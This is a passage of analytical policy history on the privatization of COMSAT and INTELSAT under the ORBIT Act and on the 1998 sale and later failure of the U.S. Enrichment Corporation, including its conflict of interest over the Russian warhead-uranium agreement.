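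### *Alpha Lyracom v. COMSAT*

In July 1989 Anselmo and his company, Alpha Lyracom, which did business as PanAmSat, sued COMSAT under the antitrust laws. They alleged that COMSAT had conspired with foreign telephone authorities to keep PanAmSat out of the market. In the final version of their complaint, they named authorities in fifteen countries, from Chile to Germany, and alleged that these authorities had refused landing rights. They also accused COMSAT of refusing to buy PanAmSat's capacity, setting up competing joint ventures in Latin America, disparaging PanAmSat to customers and interfering with Anselmo's application to defer taxes.

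The 1984 resolution was the strongest evidence, but PanAmSat could not use it. A 1976 agreement between the United States and INTELSAT gave representatives of member countries immunity from lawsuits over their official acts. Judge Keenan dismissed the case in 1990 because he concluded that COMSAT, as the American signatory, was such a representative.

In *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Communications Satellite Corporation* (Newman, 1991), an appeals court agreed that COMSAT was immune from antitrust liability for its role in INTELSAT. The court reasoned that Congress could not have required COMSAT to take part in INTELSAT under government direction and also expected it to risk liability for doing so. The 1962 Act required COMSAT's activities to be consistent with the antitrust laws, but the court applied this requirement only to COMSAT's business as a carrier. It let PanAmSat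 rewrite the complaint to cover that business.

COMSAT's immunity therefore depended on which of its two roles it was acting in, not on whether it acted alone or with others. It was immune when it voted for the resolution and took part in INTELSAT's reviews of rival systems, but it could still be liable for what it did as a carrier, such as refusing to deal with a competitor.

COMSAT's roles as INTELSAT signatory and as carrier were less separate in practice than in law, because it could oppose PanAmSat as a signatory and benefit as a carrier. PanAmSat wanted to question Richard Colino, who had headed INTELSAT when its signatories passed the resolution. The court barred questions about the resolution and would not let PanAmSat use it even as evidence of COMSAT's motives as a carrier.

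Newman's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the 1984 vote. It justified immunity partly by the government's power to instruct COMSAT, yet COMSAT had voted to boycott the systems that its own statement supported. Keenan said it was up to the executive branch to decide whether COMSAT was doing its duty as signatory. The departments and COMSAT reached a new understanding about instructions after the vote, but it gave PanAmSat no compensation.

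PanAmSat still had a fair opportunity to prove the rest of its case, as the parties questioned more than 35 current and former COMSAT employees and exchanged over 330,000 pages of documents. In September 1996 Keenan ruled for COMSAT on every claim without a trial, because PanAmSat had not produced enough evidence of a conspiracy. PanAmSat appealed only over the resolution. The case ended in May 1997, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Comsat Corporation* (1997), upheld Keenan's decision.

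COMSAT's victory does not prove there was no boycott, since the most relevant document was off limits. But PanAmSat had also searched elsewhere for years without finding convincing evidence. Congress later ended COMSAT's immunity as a signatory (*47 USC 765a*).

### Why fiber mattered more

The ban on public connections kept private satellites out of INTELSAT's most important business, but it did not apply to cables. Once companies could lay fiber-optic cable, which carries signals as pulses of light, INTELSAT faced a stronger competitor than private satellites.

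Fiber is better than a geostationary satellite for conversation. A signal takes roughly 0.24 seconds each way to travel between callers by satellite, which adds almost half a second to the wait for a reply. A signal in a transatlantic fiber cable crosses in about 0.03 seconds. Cables also avoided the echoes that callers heard on satellite circuits.

GAO's *Telecommunications* (1996) concluded that competition in international telephone service had come primarily from fiber-optic cables. These cables served 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996. American regulators had once made carriers balance their use of cables and satellites, but by 1985 congressional leaders were attacking that rule.

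Satellite companies had more success in television, which they could carry without connecting to the telephone network. By 1996 regional broadcasters generally had a choice of suppliers, although INTELSAT members owned many of those suppliers. INTELSAT still dominated broadcasts across oceans because it had more capacity and a network of ground stations in more than 136 countries. Only one American competitor, with four satellites, had almost global coverage.

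Katkin, in *Communication Breakdown*, correctly dates substantial private competition from the late 1980s, but it came much faster in telephone service than in some kinds of television. By 1996 the FCC planned to lift the remaining limits on public connections by January 1, 1997. This would let private satellites compete for telephone traffic, years after fiber had started to take it.

### Did poor countries pay more?

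INTELSAT had warned that private companies would take the profitable routes and prices would rise for everyone else. It charged the same rate for a given service on busy and quiet routes, and said this helped about sixty countries. If competitors took the busy routes, INTELSAT would have to cover its fixed costs from the quiet ones. Its consultants predicted that losing the monopoly would raise the cost of using its satellites by 15 to 36 percent.

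Even if the forecast was right, the cost of a call would have risen much less. Both INTELSAT and Orion said that ground stations and local connections accounted for 90 percent of the cost of a transatlantic call. If satellites made up the other 10 percent, a 36 percent rise in satellite costs would have added only 3.6 percent to the total. The proportions may have been different on quieter routes. But critics said that service cost more in some countries than in others mainly because of ground equipment, and averaging satellite charges did not change those equipment costs.

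The subsidy was also poorly targeted. Many of the countries with little traffic were not poor. And telephone authorities, especially in developing countries, added enormous markups to INTELSAT's charges, so the subsidy did not necessarily reach their callers.

By early 1985, INTELSAT expected to lose the argument over Orion, and it asked the United States to support a treaty amendment that would let it charge different prices on different routes instead of averaging them. This was a reasonable way to compete, but it could have ended the subsidy that INTELSAT said it was defending.

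The routes the entrants chose partly support INTELSAT's warning. Orion wanted the busy Atlantic market, but PanAmSat started with Latin America and the Caribbean, and some of its early links went to poor countries. The customers for those links were large corporations, though, and a data link for Citibank did little to help people in Haiti make telephone calls.

There is no good direct test of what happened to prices, because GAO found in 1996 that data on prices and costs were not generally available or easy to use. The best indirect evidence is that INTELSAT repeatedly found that competitors could offer more services without causing it significant economic harm, even though it had a strong incentive to find the opposite. These findings count against INTELSAT's original forecast, but only for the limited competition that the United States had allowed by then. The limits on telephone service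 may have prevented some of the damage that INTELSAT had predicted.

GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* found that most governments and signatories in developing countries still feared losing basic services without a treaty organization to guarantee them. Many satellite companies believed that private competitors already offered these countries better service at lower rates, or soon would.

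## How were COMSAT and INTELSAT privatized?

COMSAT had private shareholders from the start, so Congress did not have to sell it. In 2000 Congress removed the special rules on who could own and direct the company, which let Lockheed Martin buy all of it. INTELSAT was harder to change because it was a treaty organization with more than a hundred member countries. Congress could not order it to become a company, but could threaten to restrict its access to the American market if the conversion did not meet Congress's terms.

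### Why the charter stopped suiting COMSAT's owners

COMSAT's main privilege was being the only American seller of INTELSAT capacity. Fiber-optic cables and private satellites had made that privilege less valuable, and in September 1999 the FCC ended it by letting customers buy directly from INTELSAT. Lockheed Martin (1999), which was about to buy nearly half of COMSAT, said it could not yet tell how much the decision would cost the company.

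COMSAT had also tried to expand into businesses unrelated to its charter. In 1989 it bought the Denver Nuggets basketball team with two partners, whom it bought out in 1992. In 1995 it bought a hockey team in Quebec and moved it to Denver as the Colorado Avalanche. The Avalanche won the championship in their first season in Denver, but the Nuggets sank to 11 wins and 71 losses in 1997–98, and building an arena for the two teams was expensive. By 1997 COMSAT was trying to get out of sports. The 1962 Act had listed only satellite activities as the company's purposes, so this episode suggests that a statement of purpose does little to keep a chartered company to its task.

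A larger company might have made better use of COMSAT, but the Act prevented an ordinary takeover. No shareholder other than a carrier could own more than 10 percent of the voting stock.

### Lockheed Martin's two-step purchase

In September 1998 Lockheed agreed to buy COMSAT for $2.7 billion. The companies expected regulators to take six to nine months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed to Acquire Comsat for $2.7 Billion*, but the purchase took almost two years.

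Lockheed began its takeover of COMSAT by becoming a carrier, which let it avoid the 10 percent limit. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that Lockheed had applied to the FCC for carrier status so that it could buy up to 49 percent of COMSAT for cash. The Act allowed all carriers together to own up to 50 percent, an exception Congress had written for telephone and telegraph companies such as AT&T.

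COMSAT's shareholders approved the merger in August 1999, and Lockheed bought the 49 percent in September for about $1.2 billion, or $45.50 a share. Lockheed Martin's merger prospectus called this a "non-controlling interest". The description was accurate because the Act still prevented any large carrier from voting for more than three of the fifteen directors. Lockheed could not buy the rest until Congress changed the law.

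Congress did so in March 2000. In August, Lockheed exchanged one of its own shares for each remaining COMSAT share. Marine Link's *Lockheed Martin, Comsat Combination Completed* (2000) valued the swap at about $790 million. The Washington Times (2000) put the whole purchase at $2 billion, about $700 million less than the price announced in 1998.

The difference came from Lockheed's falling share price. Based on what Lockheed paid for the first 49 percent, the $790 million works out to roughly $29 a share in the second step. Lockheed had sharply cut its financial forecasts in June 1999. If the regulators had kept to the companies' original timetable, the exchange would have taken place around then or earlier, so the delay probably cost COMSAT's shareholders a good deal.

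The purchase did not work out well for Lockheed either. In December 2001, sixteen months after completing it, Lockheed announced it was leaving the telecommunications services business. It had already sold COMSAT Labs to the satellite company Viasat, and it sold the mobile communications unit to Telenor of Norway for $116.5 million. In 2004 it agreed to sell another unit, COMSAT General, to the privatized Intelsat for $90 million.

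### What each side wanted from Congress

Lockheed and COMSAT wanted Congress to lift the ownership limit. The Senate passed a bill to do so in July 1999, but a month later nobody had introduced a similar measure in the House.

PanAmSat and several other private American rivals of INTELSAT formed an alliance to press for an end to the intergovernmental satellite organizations and to COMSAT's monopoly. They complained that INTELSAT was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax, and that many of its signatories also decided whether rivals could enter their countries. They argued that competition would never be fair until INTELSAT became an ordinary company.

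INTELSAT's own leaders had reached a similar conclusion because, according to GAO, they thought that so many governments made decisions too slowly to keep up with private competitors. In 1999, before Congress had passed its law, INTELSAT announced that it would become a company. The remaining dispute was therefore mostly about timing and terms, especially how much of the new company the old signatories could keep.

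Congress settled these matters together in the Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act (ORBIT Act), which became law on March 17, 2000. The act allowed Lockheed to complete its purchase and gave the rivals direct access to INTELSAT and strict conditions on its conversion. It also gave COMSAT some protection, because customers could not use the new right of direct access to break their existing contracts.

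In August 2000 the European Commission warned that the ORBIT Act might conflict with American commitments at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and said it would consider a formal complaint if the United States used the Act against European interests. No complaint followed, because the FCC approved INTELSAT's plan and never had to bar INTELSAT from the American market.

### The tests and the penalties

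The ORBIT Act, which Congress added to the 1962 Act as a new title, set the conditions for a "pro-competitive" privatization of INTELSAT. It did the same for Inmarsat, a similar organization for communications with ships, in which COMSAT was also the American signatory. The table compares the main conditions for INTELSAT with what happened, mostly as GAO reported it in 2004.

| Test | What happened |
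|---|---|
| Convert into a company by April 1, 2001 | INTELSAT transferred its assets on July 18, 2001 |
| Give up legal privileges and immunities | The new parent company came under Bermuda's tax and liability laws |
| Incorporate where the law protects competition and the country has opened its satellite market under WTO rules | The FCC accepted Bermuda for the parent and the United States for a subsidiary |
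| Have a board on which most directors are independent of the signatories | The FCC accepted the company's measures to ensure this |
| Sell shares to the public and substantially dilute the signatories' holdings | The company promised a sale but did not hold one, and Congress later allowed an alternative |

Another test in the ORBIT Act required technical coordination to go through the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for radio frequencies. This was meant to stop INTELSAT from reviewing rivals such as Orion and PanAmSat under its treaty.

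If INTELSAT failed the tests, the FCC had to restrict or refuse its applications to sell "non-core" services in the United States, which were essentially everything except ordinary telephone calls and occasional television broadcasts. The FCC could also revoke permissions it had already given, but it could not cut off services that American security agencies needed. Until INTELSAT passed, it could not offer additional services, and the US government had to oppose its requests for new orbital positions.

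Congress also pressured other governments. It let the FCC limit what American carriers paid telephone companies in certain countries outside the WTO if those countries kept out private satellites or did not support privatization.

### The end of COMSAT's privileges

The ORBIT Act ended the immunity that had protected COMSAT in PanAmSat's antitrust suit, but only for future conduct. COMSAT kept immunity for anything it did on a specific, written instruction from the US government. If a court found COMSAT liable as a signatory, it would pay damages only in proportion to its share of INTELSAT.

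The new rule was much better than the old one. It would have protected COMSAT's vote for the 1984 resolution against separate satellite systems only if the government had ordered it in writing.

Congress ended the rest of the charter in stages. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code, 2004 Edition* (2004) records that the sections on COMSAT's board and stock lapsed on March 17, 2000, the day the ORBIT Act became law. This ended the requirements for presidentially appointed directors, the carriers' board seats and the ownership limits. The section on COMSAT's powers lapsed on July 18, 2001, when INTELSAT's signatories received shares in the new company. According to a later edition from the U.S. Government Publishing Office, an FCC order of April 15, 2005, ended most of the remaining provisions, including COMSAT's status as a carrier, its duty to notify the State Department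 of foreign negotiations, and the original statement of national goals.

From August 2000 to July 2001, COMSAT represented the United States in INTELSAT as a wholly owned subsidiary of Lockheed Martin, with no directors appointed by the President. The President still had general power to supervise its foreign dealings. But if such directors had been essential to controlling an American signatory, Congress would have been unwise to remove them sixteen months before COMSAT's role ended.

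### INTELSAT becomes a company

In July 2001 INTELSAT transferred nearly all its assets and debts to Intelsat, Ltd., a holding company in Bermuda. The signatories received shares in proportion to their investments. Lockheed got 21.8 percent through COMSAT, four times the share of the next-largest owner, the Indian carrier Videsh Sanchar Nigam.

At first the conversion changed INTELSAT's legal form much more than its ownership. GAO found that former signatories owned 86.1 percent of the company in July 2001 and still owned 76.6 percent in May 2004. The 2004 figure was 54.8 percent without the shares of Lockheed, which had never been a signatory itself.

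The public share sale was supposed to fix this. The original deadline was October 2001, but the FCC and Congress repeatedly postponed it, with the FCC citing poor market conditions. *Shark Attack in Space* (Mechanick, October 2003) called the ORBIT Act one of the strangest laws Congress had ever passed and said it was having major repercussions for the satellite industry. Satellite Today's *IPO Would Unshackle Intelsat From ORBIT Act* (2004) reported that Intelsat planned to sell shares in spring 2004. Congress postponed the deadline again in May, and Intelsat withdrew its plans later that month.

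In August 2004 Intelsat's board agreed to sell the company to four private-equity firms. Congress changed the ORBIT Act in October to let Intelsat skip the public sale if former signatories no longer had effective control or most of the financial interest. The buyers completed the $3.1 billion purchase in January 2005. In April the FCC ruled that Intelsat had met every requirement, which SpaceNews (2005) said freed it to offer services such as direct-to-home satellite television.

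The sale broke the link between Intelsat and the national telephone companies, which was the main purpose of the share sale. But it gave the public no chance to buy shares, and it put the whole company under the control of four investment firms. At the sale price, Lockheed's 21.8 percent stake was worth about $680 million, roughly a third of what Lockheed had paid for all of COMSAT.

### Private equity, bankruptcy and SES

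In July 2006 Intelsat bought PanAmSat, its first private rival, and became the world's largest operator of satellites serving fixed ground stations. The private-equity firm BC Partners announced in June 2007 that it had bought 76 percent of Intelsat for about €3.75 billion. Intelsat sold shares to the public in April 2013 and raised a net $550 million, which was small compared with its $15.9 billion of debt.

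Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, owing more than $15 billion. It hoped to raise money for satellites that would let it vacate radio frequencies wanted for 5G mobile service. It could receive up to $4.86 billion for vacating them. Intelsat left bankruptcy in February 2022 with its debt reduced to about $7 billion. The Luxembourg satellite company SES agreed to buy Intelsat for $3.1 billion in April 2024 and completed the purchase in July 2025 for about $2.6 billion in cash, plus rights to possible later payments.

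### Which public obligations survived?

INTELSAT's members kept a small intergovernmental body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), to monitor the public obligations of the new company, Intelsat. The company had to maintain worldwide connections. It also had to honor INTELSAT's existing "lifeline" commitments to customers in countries that had low incomes, or had few telephone facilities and depended heavily on its satellites.

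These duties outlasted several changes of owner, at least formally. ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) still refers to the Public Services Agreement and Lifeline Connectivity Obligations. ITSO monitors the company, but it has no power comparable to the FCC's power to close the American market. Congress could have used the FCC's power to protect lifeline service, but none of the ORBIT Act's tests for INTELSAT required service to poor countries. The 1962 Act's goal of serving such countries also lapsed in April 2005.

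Congress took more care over safety at sea. In 2000 it said the United States should "seek to preserve" satellite capacity for the global maritime distress system, which Inmarsat carried. The current text omits "seek to" and requires the United States to preserve that capacity.

### Did access and prices improve?

For its 2004 review, GAO interviewed five satellite companies and six scholars and lawyers. All five companies said access to foreign markets had improved, but most of those interviewed credited WTO agreements and the privatization of national telephone companies. Only one company said the ORBIT Act had helped, by weakening the telephone companies' financial reason to favor Intelsat.

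Some companies still reported problems, including slow licensing, long-standing relationships with Intelsat, and rules favoring domestic satellites. The FCC replied that their complaints were not specific enough to justify action. The US trade representative had received no complaints.

GAO did not design its review to measure prices, and the groups it interviewed did not include customers in poor countries. The FCC was more positive. It concluded in one annual report that the goal of a fully competitive satellite market was, on the whole, being met, and in 2017 it described both privatizations as successful. But the FCC was judging a law it administered, and a general statement about competition does not show that privatization lowered customers' prices. Congress ended the annual reports in 2018.

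### Did the charter provide for its own ending?

The 1962 Act gave Congress the power to end COMSAT's special status, but it set no expiry date and no test for deciding when COMSAT had finished its work. It also did not explain how to remove the ownership limits, replace the American signatory or protect service to poor countries afterward.

Congress therefore had to improvise, with a takeover already half complete. It sensibly staged the repeal so that COMSAT kept its legal powers until the signatories had shares in the new company. It set the deadlines for share sales much less carefully. After the amendments of October 2004, Inmarsat's successor had until June 30, 2005, to hold its sale, but the FCC could "extend" that deadline only to December 31, 2004, six months earlier.

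The ownership limit gave Congress leverage when it ended COMSAT's privileges, though the limit was probably not intended for that purpose. Lockheed could not finish buying COMSAT without a new law, so Congress had a reason to act and something valuable to offer. Congress would have had less leverage if shareholders had been free to sell the whole company in 1998.

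## Why did the privatized uranium enrichment company fail?

The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) failed mainly because it depended on obsolete plants and never managed to replace them. The terms of its 1998 privatization made that failure more likely. They also left a private company in charge of buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, a disarmament task that competed with its own production.

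### What USEC sold

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Enrichment raises that share to 3 to 5 percent for commercial reactor fuel and more than 90 percent for weapons-grade uranium, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000).

The industry measures enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). If a plant turns *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of waste, the work in SWU is *P*·V(*p*) + *W*·V(*w*) − *F*·V(*f*), where *p*, *w* and *f* are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed, and V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). With 0.3 percent uranium-235 left in the waste, a kilogram of 4.5 percent reactor fuel takes about 10 kilograms of natural uranium and 6.2 SWU. A kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes about 193 SWU, but roughly 70 percent of that work is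 done by the time the uranium reaches 4.5 percent, so a country that can make reactor fuel has most of what it needs to make bomb material.

The formula also explains why old warheads had commercial value. Soviet plants had already enriched the warheads' uranium, so once diluted, it could replace SWU that an American plant would otherwise have sold.

### From government business to private company

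The Atomic Energy Commission built enrichment plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and near Portsmouth, Ohio, in the 1950s to supply the weapons program. By the 1960s the commission no longer needed the plants for bombs and began using them to enrich uranium for power stations. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 created USEC as a wholly owned government corporation, which took over the enrichment business in 1993 and leased the plants from the Department of Energy. Congress told USEC to operate commercially and prepare for sale.

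In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons over twenty years, for about $12 billion. Russia would dilute the uranium to reactor grade before shipping it. USEC became the American executive agent, so it alone bought the fuel from Russia and resold it to electric utilities.

The USEC Privatization Act of 1996 allowed the government to sell USEC on several conditions. The company had to be viable in the long term, both plants had to keep operating, the country had to retain a reliable domestic supply of uranium and enrichment, and the sale could not harm national security. The government was to seek the highest price only after meeting these conditions. For three years, Congress also barred anyone from owning more than 10 percent of the company.

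### How the government chose a share sale

*Uranium Enrichment*, GAO's review of the privatization plan, had advised that an official with nothing to gain should lead the sale. Congress gave the job to the Secretary of the Treasury. GAO later said this arrangement helped raise about $800 million more than the government had expected.

USEC's own board had to recommend how to sell the company. Two groups of companies wanted to buy it outright, one including Lockheed Martin and the Carlyle Group, and the other led by General Atomics and Texas Pacific Group. The alternative was to sell shares to the public, which would leave USEC's managers in charge. Nuclear Engineering International's *USEC sale to be share offering* reported that neither group had made an acceptable bid.

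The board's secret transcripts show that technology mattered too. Richard Miller, an analyst for the union that represented the plants' workers, obtained them through a lawsuit and described them to Congress in 2000 (House Committee on Commerce, *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation*). USEC's managers planned to replace the old plants with a laser process called AVLIS, on which the Department of Energy had already spent $1.7 billion. Both groups of bidders told the board they would limit or postpone spending on AVLIS. One director noted that the company had relied on a single source of information about the process and that several outsiders now disagreed with that source.

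The chairman, William Rainer, said there was no time to bring in an independent expert, so he asked USEC's chief executive, William Timbers, to respond to the bidders. Timbers told the board that he was "very biased" toward his own plan and that six outside studies supported AVLIS. The union later obtained one of these studies, from 1994, which estimated that an AVLIS plant would usually take 16 to 18 years to recover its costs. Three of the five directors voted for the share sale, one voted against and one abstained.

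The people advising the board stood to gain from privatization. Timbers earned $325,000 a year at the government corporation. The private company raised his salary to $600,000 and gave him a bonus of $617,625, plus shares. J.P. Morgan, the board's supposedly independent financial adviser, stood to earn a $7.5 million success fee if privatization went ahead. Rainer had waived the conflict-of-interest rules for Timbers, and the Justice Department told the union that the waiver made prosecution hopeless. Miller's union opposed the sale, so his selection of quotations may be unfair to the board, but the managers' conflict of interest is clear without the quotations. Treasury's leadership did not correct for it, because Treasury seems to have depended largely on USEC for information.

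The government received about $1.9 billion from the sale of USEC in July 1998, nearly $1.4 billion from shares and $500 million from USEC's borrowing. It also kept $1.2 billion in cash from USEC's Treasury accounts, which is why Timbers could tell Congress that taxpayers had received more than $3 billion. But the government already owned that cash, so it was not really a gain from the sale.

When it was privatized, USEC also kept about 73 million pounds of natural uranium that the Department of Energy had transferred to it since 1993. At late-1990s prices, which fell from about $15 a pound to $9, this was worth roughly $660 million to $1.1 billion. Much of what investors paid was therefore for a stockpile that the government could have sold separately.

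### The disarmament task and the shareholders

USEC had agreed to buy enrichment from Russia at a price that would rise only with inflation until the end of 2001. According to Miller's figures for 2000, USEC paid Russia $88 per SWU, including shipping. Its own production cost more than $95 per SWU on average, but much of that was fixed cost, which it had to pay however little it produced. Except in summer, when electricity was expensive, producing an additional SWU cost it only about $60. Its customers were paying about $110 on average under old contracts but $80–85 under new ones, less than it paid Russia. The table uses $82 for a new contract.

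| Sale price per SWU | Profit on a Russian SWU at $88 | Profit using USEC's average cost of $95 | Profit on one more USEC SWU at $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 (old contract) | $22 | $15 | $50 |
| $82 (new contract) | −$6 | −$13 | $22 |

Russian uranium was priced below USEC's average production cost, but each imported SWU saved the company only the $60 that making one more would have cost. Each import therefore left USEC $28 worse off, whatever the customer paid. The agreement brought in 5.5 million SWU a year. If USEC could have made them for $60 during eight months of the year, the imports cost it about $103 million annually, close to the $100 million that Miller reported.

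The imports also displaced 47 percent of USEC's own production, according to Miller, which spread the plants' fixed costs over fewer SWU. The average cost per SWU rose from $78.50 in 1995 to about $97 in 2000.

USEC still had reason to keep the Russian contract, because if it resigned, another company could sell the same uranium to its customers. It did best by remaining the only importer while keeping the price and volume down. This conflicted with the public purpose of the contract, which was to remove bomb material from Russia as quickly as possible. COMSAT had a similar conflict with its partners' interests when it managed INTELSAT for them.

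### Stiglitz's objections and the replies

The economist Joseph Stiglitz had argued against the sale inside the Clinton administration, where he chaired the Council of Economic Advisers until 1997. In testimony to the House Committee on Commerce, he called it an unusually easy decision because the risks were large and the potential gains almost nonexistent. He argued that a private USEC would have good reason to slow the Russian imports, and he doubted that regulators could stop it. He thought the government corporation had already made most of the possible efficiency gains. USEC also had few rivals, all wholly or partly owned by governments, so there was little of the private competition that usually justifies a privatization.

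Some people in the administration wanted to use the proceeds to help balance the budget. Stiglitz thought this made no sense, because selling an asset brings in money once and gives up its future income.

Stiglitz's most serious evidence came from before the sale. He said that Russia had offered to sell much more uranium, and that USEC had declined and paid what he called "hush money" to keep the agreement secret. USEC's representatives then assured officials at a White House meeting that they would never slow the imports, not knowing that some of those present had heard about the agreement. If Stiglitz was right, the conflict began before privatization, when Congress told a government corporation to make a profit, and selling the company made the conflict harder to correct.

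Gary Gensler, who defended the sale for the Treasury, replied that the agencies had followed the process Congress laid down and made the best decision they could with the information available, and that markets had changed since. He added that Treasury had obtained promises from USEC about layoffs and plant closures that the law did not explicitly require. Ernest Moniz of the Department of Energy argued that USEC had received a fair package. Along with its responsibilities, it had profitable contracts, cheap electricity, a large stock of uranium and almost no liability for old pollution, and the price it agreed with Russia was below the market price when it signed. Moniz considered USEC's decision to remain executive agent the best evidence that the role was worth having.

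Moniz's argument has merit, but it doesn't address the objection that the Russian contract could be valuable to USEC as a monopoly and still give the company a reason to import less than the government wanted. In 2001 the physicist Thomas Neff, who had conceived the uranium agreement, argued in the Arms Control Association's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* that USEC's conduct had often conflicted with the agreement's public purposes. USEC's defenders replied in the association's *A Response to Thomas Neff's 'Decision Time for the HEU Deal'* that national security and the company's commercial interests were aligned. Both interests favored keeping the agreement alive, but they differed on price and volume.

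### Did the conflict damage the uranium agreement?

The uranium agreement with Russia ran into real trouble but survived. Critics in *Multinational Monitor* (1995) predicted that it would collapse in 1996 because USEC and Russia would not agree on a price, but the two sides agreed on one that November. USEC paid on time and accepted every shipment. By October 2000 Russia had diluted about 103 metric tons of weapons uranium, more than the original contract had called for, although deliveries had fallen behind a faster schedule that the two sides adopted later. Russia had supplied the full 500 metric tons by 2013, according to the Columbia Climate School's *Fletcher Newton Oral History* (2026).

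GAO counted five delays in the first five years. One involved faulty shipping cylinders and another a Swiss company's legal claim against Russia. The other three arose because Russia could not sell the natural uranium it received in exchange for its deliveries. Selling that uranium was supposed to provide a third of Russia's income from the deal. American and European trade restrictions and falling prices were partly responsible for the lack of sales.

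USEC contributed to the fall in prices by selling its stockpile. Its revenue from natural uranium rose from $25.9 million in 1997 to $101.6 million in 2000, even though the price was dropping. The stockpile had made USEC more attractive to investors, but selling it reduced the value of Russia's uranium. In October 1998, three months after the share sale, Congress appropriated $325 million, equal to about a sixth of the government's proceeds from the sale, to buy uranium that Russia had been unable to sell. This money went to rescue an agreement that USEC was supposed to carry out commercially. Privatization was not solely to blame, because Russia had first stopped deliveries in 1997.

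In 1999 USEC considered resigning as executive agent unless the government paid it $200 million over two years. It was still making money on the Russian uranium, but less than it had expected when the government sold the company. The Department of Energy questioned USEC's figures and refused to pay, and USEC stayed on as executive agent.

The government was not prepared for USEC to resign as its agent. President Clinton had created an interagency Enrichment Oversight Committee in 1998 and told it to establish procedures for choosing a replacement. The committee had still not done so a year after USEC threatened to resign. Officials did interview other companies, but a National Security Council official told GAO that a formal plan was unnecessary because USEC was unlikely to resign.

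### The promise to keep both plants open

Treasury's agreement with USEC required the company to operate both plants until January 2005, with several exceptions. One applied if USEC's credit rating fell below investment grade. This exception was a poor choice because managers could lower the rating by borrowing money or paying it out to shareholders.

By early 2000 USEC was borrowing heavily, buying back its own shares and paying dividends larger than its earnings. On February 3 it announced another buyback of 20 million shares, and the next day Standard & Poor's cut its rating to junk. Miller accused USEC of engineering the downgrade in order to close a plant. He cited a Morgan Stanley analyst's report describing how aggressive buybacks could produce exactly this result and save $100 million a year.

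That report is dated February 4, a day after USEC announced the buyback, which weakens it as evidence. Miller said the bank had earlier given USEC the same advice privately, but he offered no document to support this. USEC's earnings were also falling steeply, so it might have lost its rating anyway. Whatever the managers intended, the agreement let them spend money on shareholders and then escape a public commitment because the company was financially weak.

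In June 2000 USEC announced that it would stop enriching uranium at Portsmouth a year later. The Department of Energy then announced a $630 million program, part of which would keep the plant on standby for five years in case the country needed it.

### Why the government kept supporting USEC

USEC supplied nearly three-quarters of the enrichment that North American utilities bought, and it was the only company enriching uranium in the United States. Representative Bart Stupak told the 2000 hearing that one report had recommended USEC's junk bonds to investors because the government would not let the company fail. Fannie Mae's lenders had also assumed that the government would not let Fannie Mae fail.

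The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulated USEC, had a similar problem. The law barred it from certifying USEC's plants if doing so would harm the country's supply of enriched uranium. The Commission reviewed USEC's finances after the downgrade, and its chairman concluded that withdrawing the certificate would itself harm the supply. The Commission therefore could not use its strongest sanction, however bad USEC's finances were.

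Some later federal help compensated USEC for the government's own mistakes. About a fifth of the 45,000 metric tons of uranium that USEC received before it was privatized turned out to contain technetium, a radioactive metal. GAO reported that the Department of Energy paid USEC to remove it, partly with money from selling government uranium.

Other deals are harder to defend. In 2011 GAO found that the Department of Energy had broken federal law by selling uranium through USEC without depositing the value of the proceeds in the Treasury. GAO later questioned four more transfers from 2012 and 2013. According to the Washington Examiner's *Energy Department acted illegally in transferring uranium to private firm USEC*, GAO believed the Department probably had no authority for the largest of them. The Department disagreed. According to a Department presentation cited by Senator Markey's office,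 making fuel for the production of tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons, would have cost about $388 million by diluting existing weapons uranium and between $616 million and $1.02 billion by using USEC's Paducah plant.

None of this support produced a replacement for the old plants. USEC had abandoned AVLIS in June 1999, less than a year after the share sale, and turned to centrifuges, which its European competitors already used. It planned a centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, but in 2013 it was still trying to prove that the project could work commercially, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2013). That May, USEC stopped enriching uranium at Paducah, its last working plant. It went bankrupt in 2014 and emerged later that year as Centrus Energy.

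Centrus still relies on federal money for its centrifuges. In 2023 it began producing small amounts of a more highly enriched reactor fuel at the Portsmouth site under a contract with the Department of Energy. In January 2026 the Department awarded $2.7 billion for new enrichment capacity. Instead of relying on one company, as it had before, it split the money equally among a Centrus subsidiary, the start-up General Matter and the French company Orano.

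### Bad design, old technology or a falling market?

The Fukushima disaster in March 2011 is the weakest of the usual explanations. Japan shut down its reactors, Germany closed some of its own, and demand for enrichment fell just when USEC needed investors for its centrifuges. This probably hastened the bankruptcy. But USEC had lost its investment-grade rating eleven years before the disaster, and Government Executive (2001) was already reporting that it might soon fail.

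An earlier fall in the market is a more plausible cause of the failure. Timbers told Congress that enrichment prices had dropped 15 percent, and demand 18 percent, in the 22 months after the sale. However, critics had warned about excess capacity and falling prices before the sale, so this was a known risk. In 2000, Miller quoted an analyst who doubted that USEC would exist in its current form two or three years later, but it lasted until 2014 and so had more than a decade to build a new plant.

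USEC's old technology explains more of its failure. Its plants used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through a long series of filters and needs enormous amounts of electricity. Power made up 50 to 55 percent of USEC's production costs, and the summer price of power at its Paducah plant tripled after privatization. Any owner, including the government, would have had this problem.

The design of the sale affected whether USEC could solve the problem. The board preferred a share sale partly because it would pay for AVLIS, but it had no independent check on whether AVLIS was likely to work. The new company then paid large sums to shareholders when it needed more than a billion dollars for a new plant. It also had to absorb the Russian imports, which left its old plants half idle.

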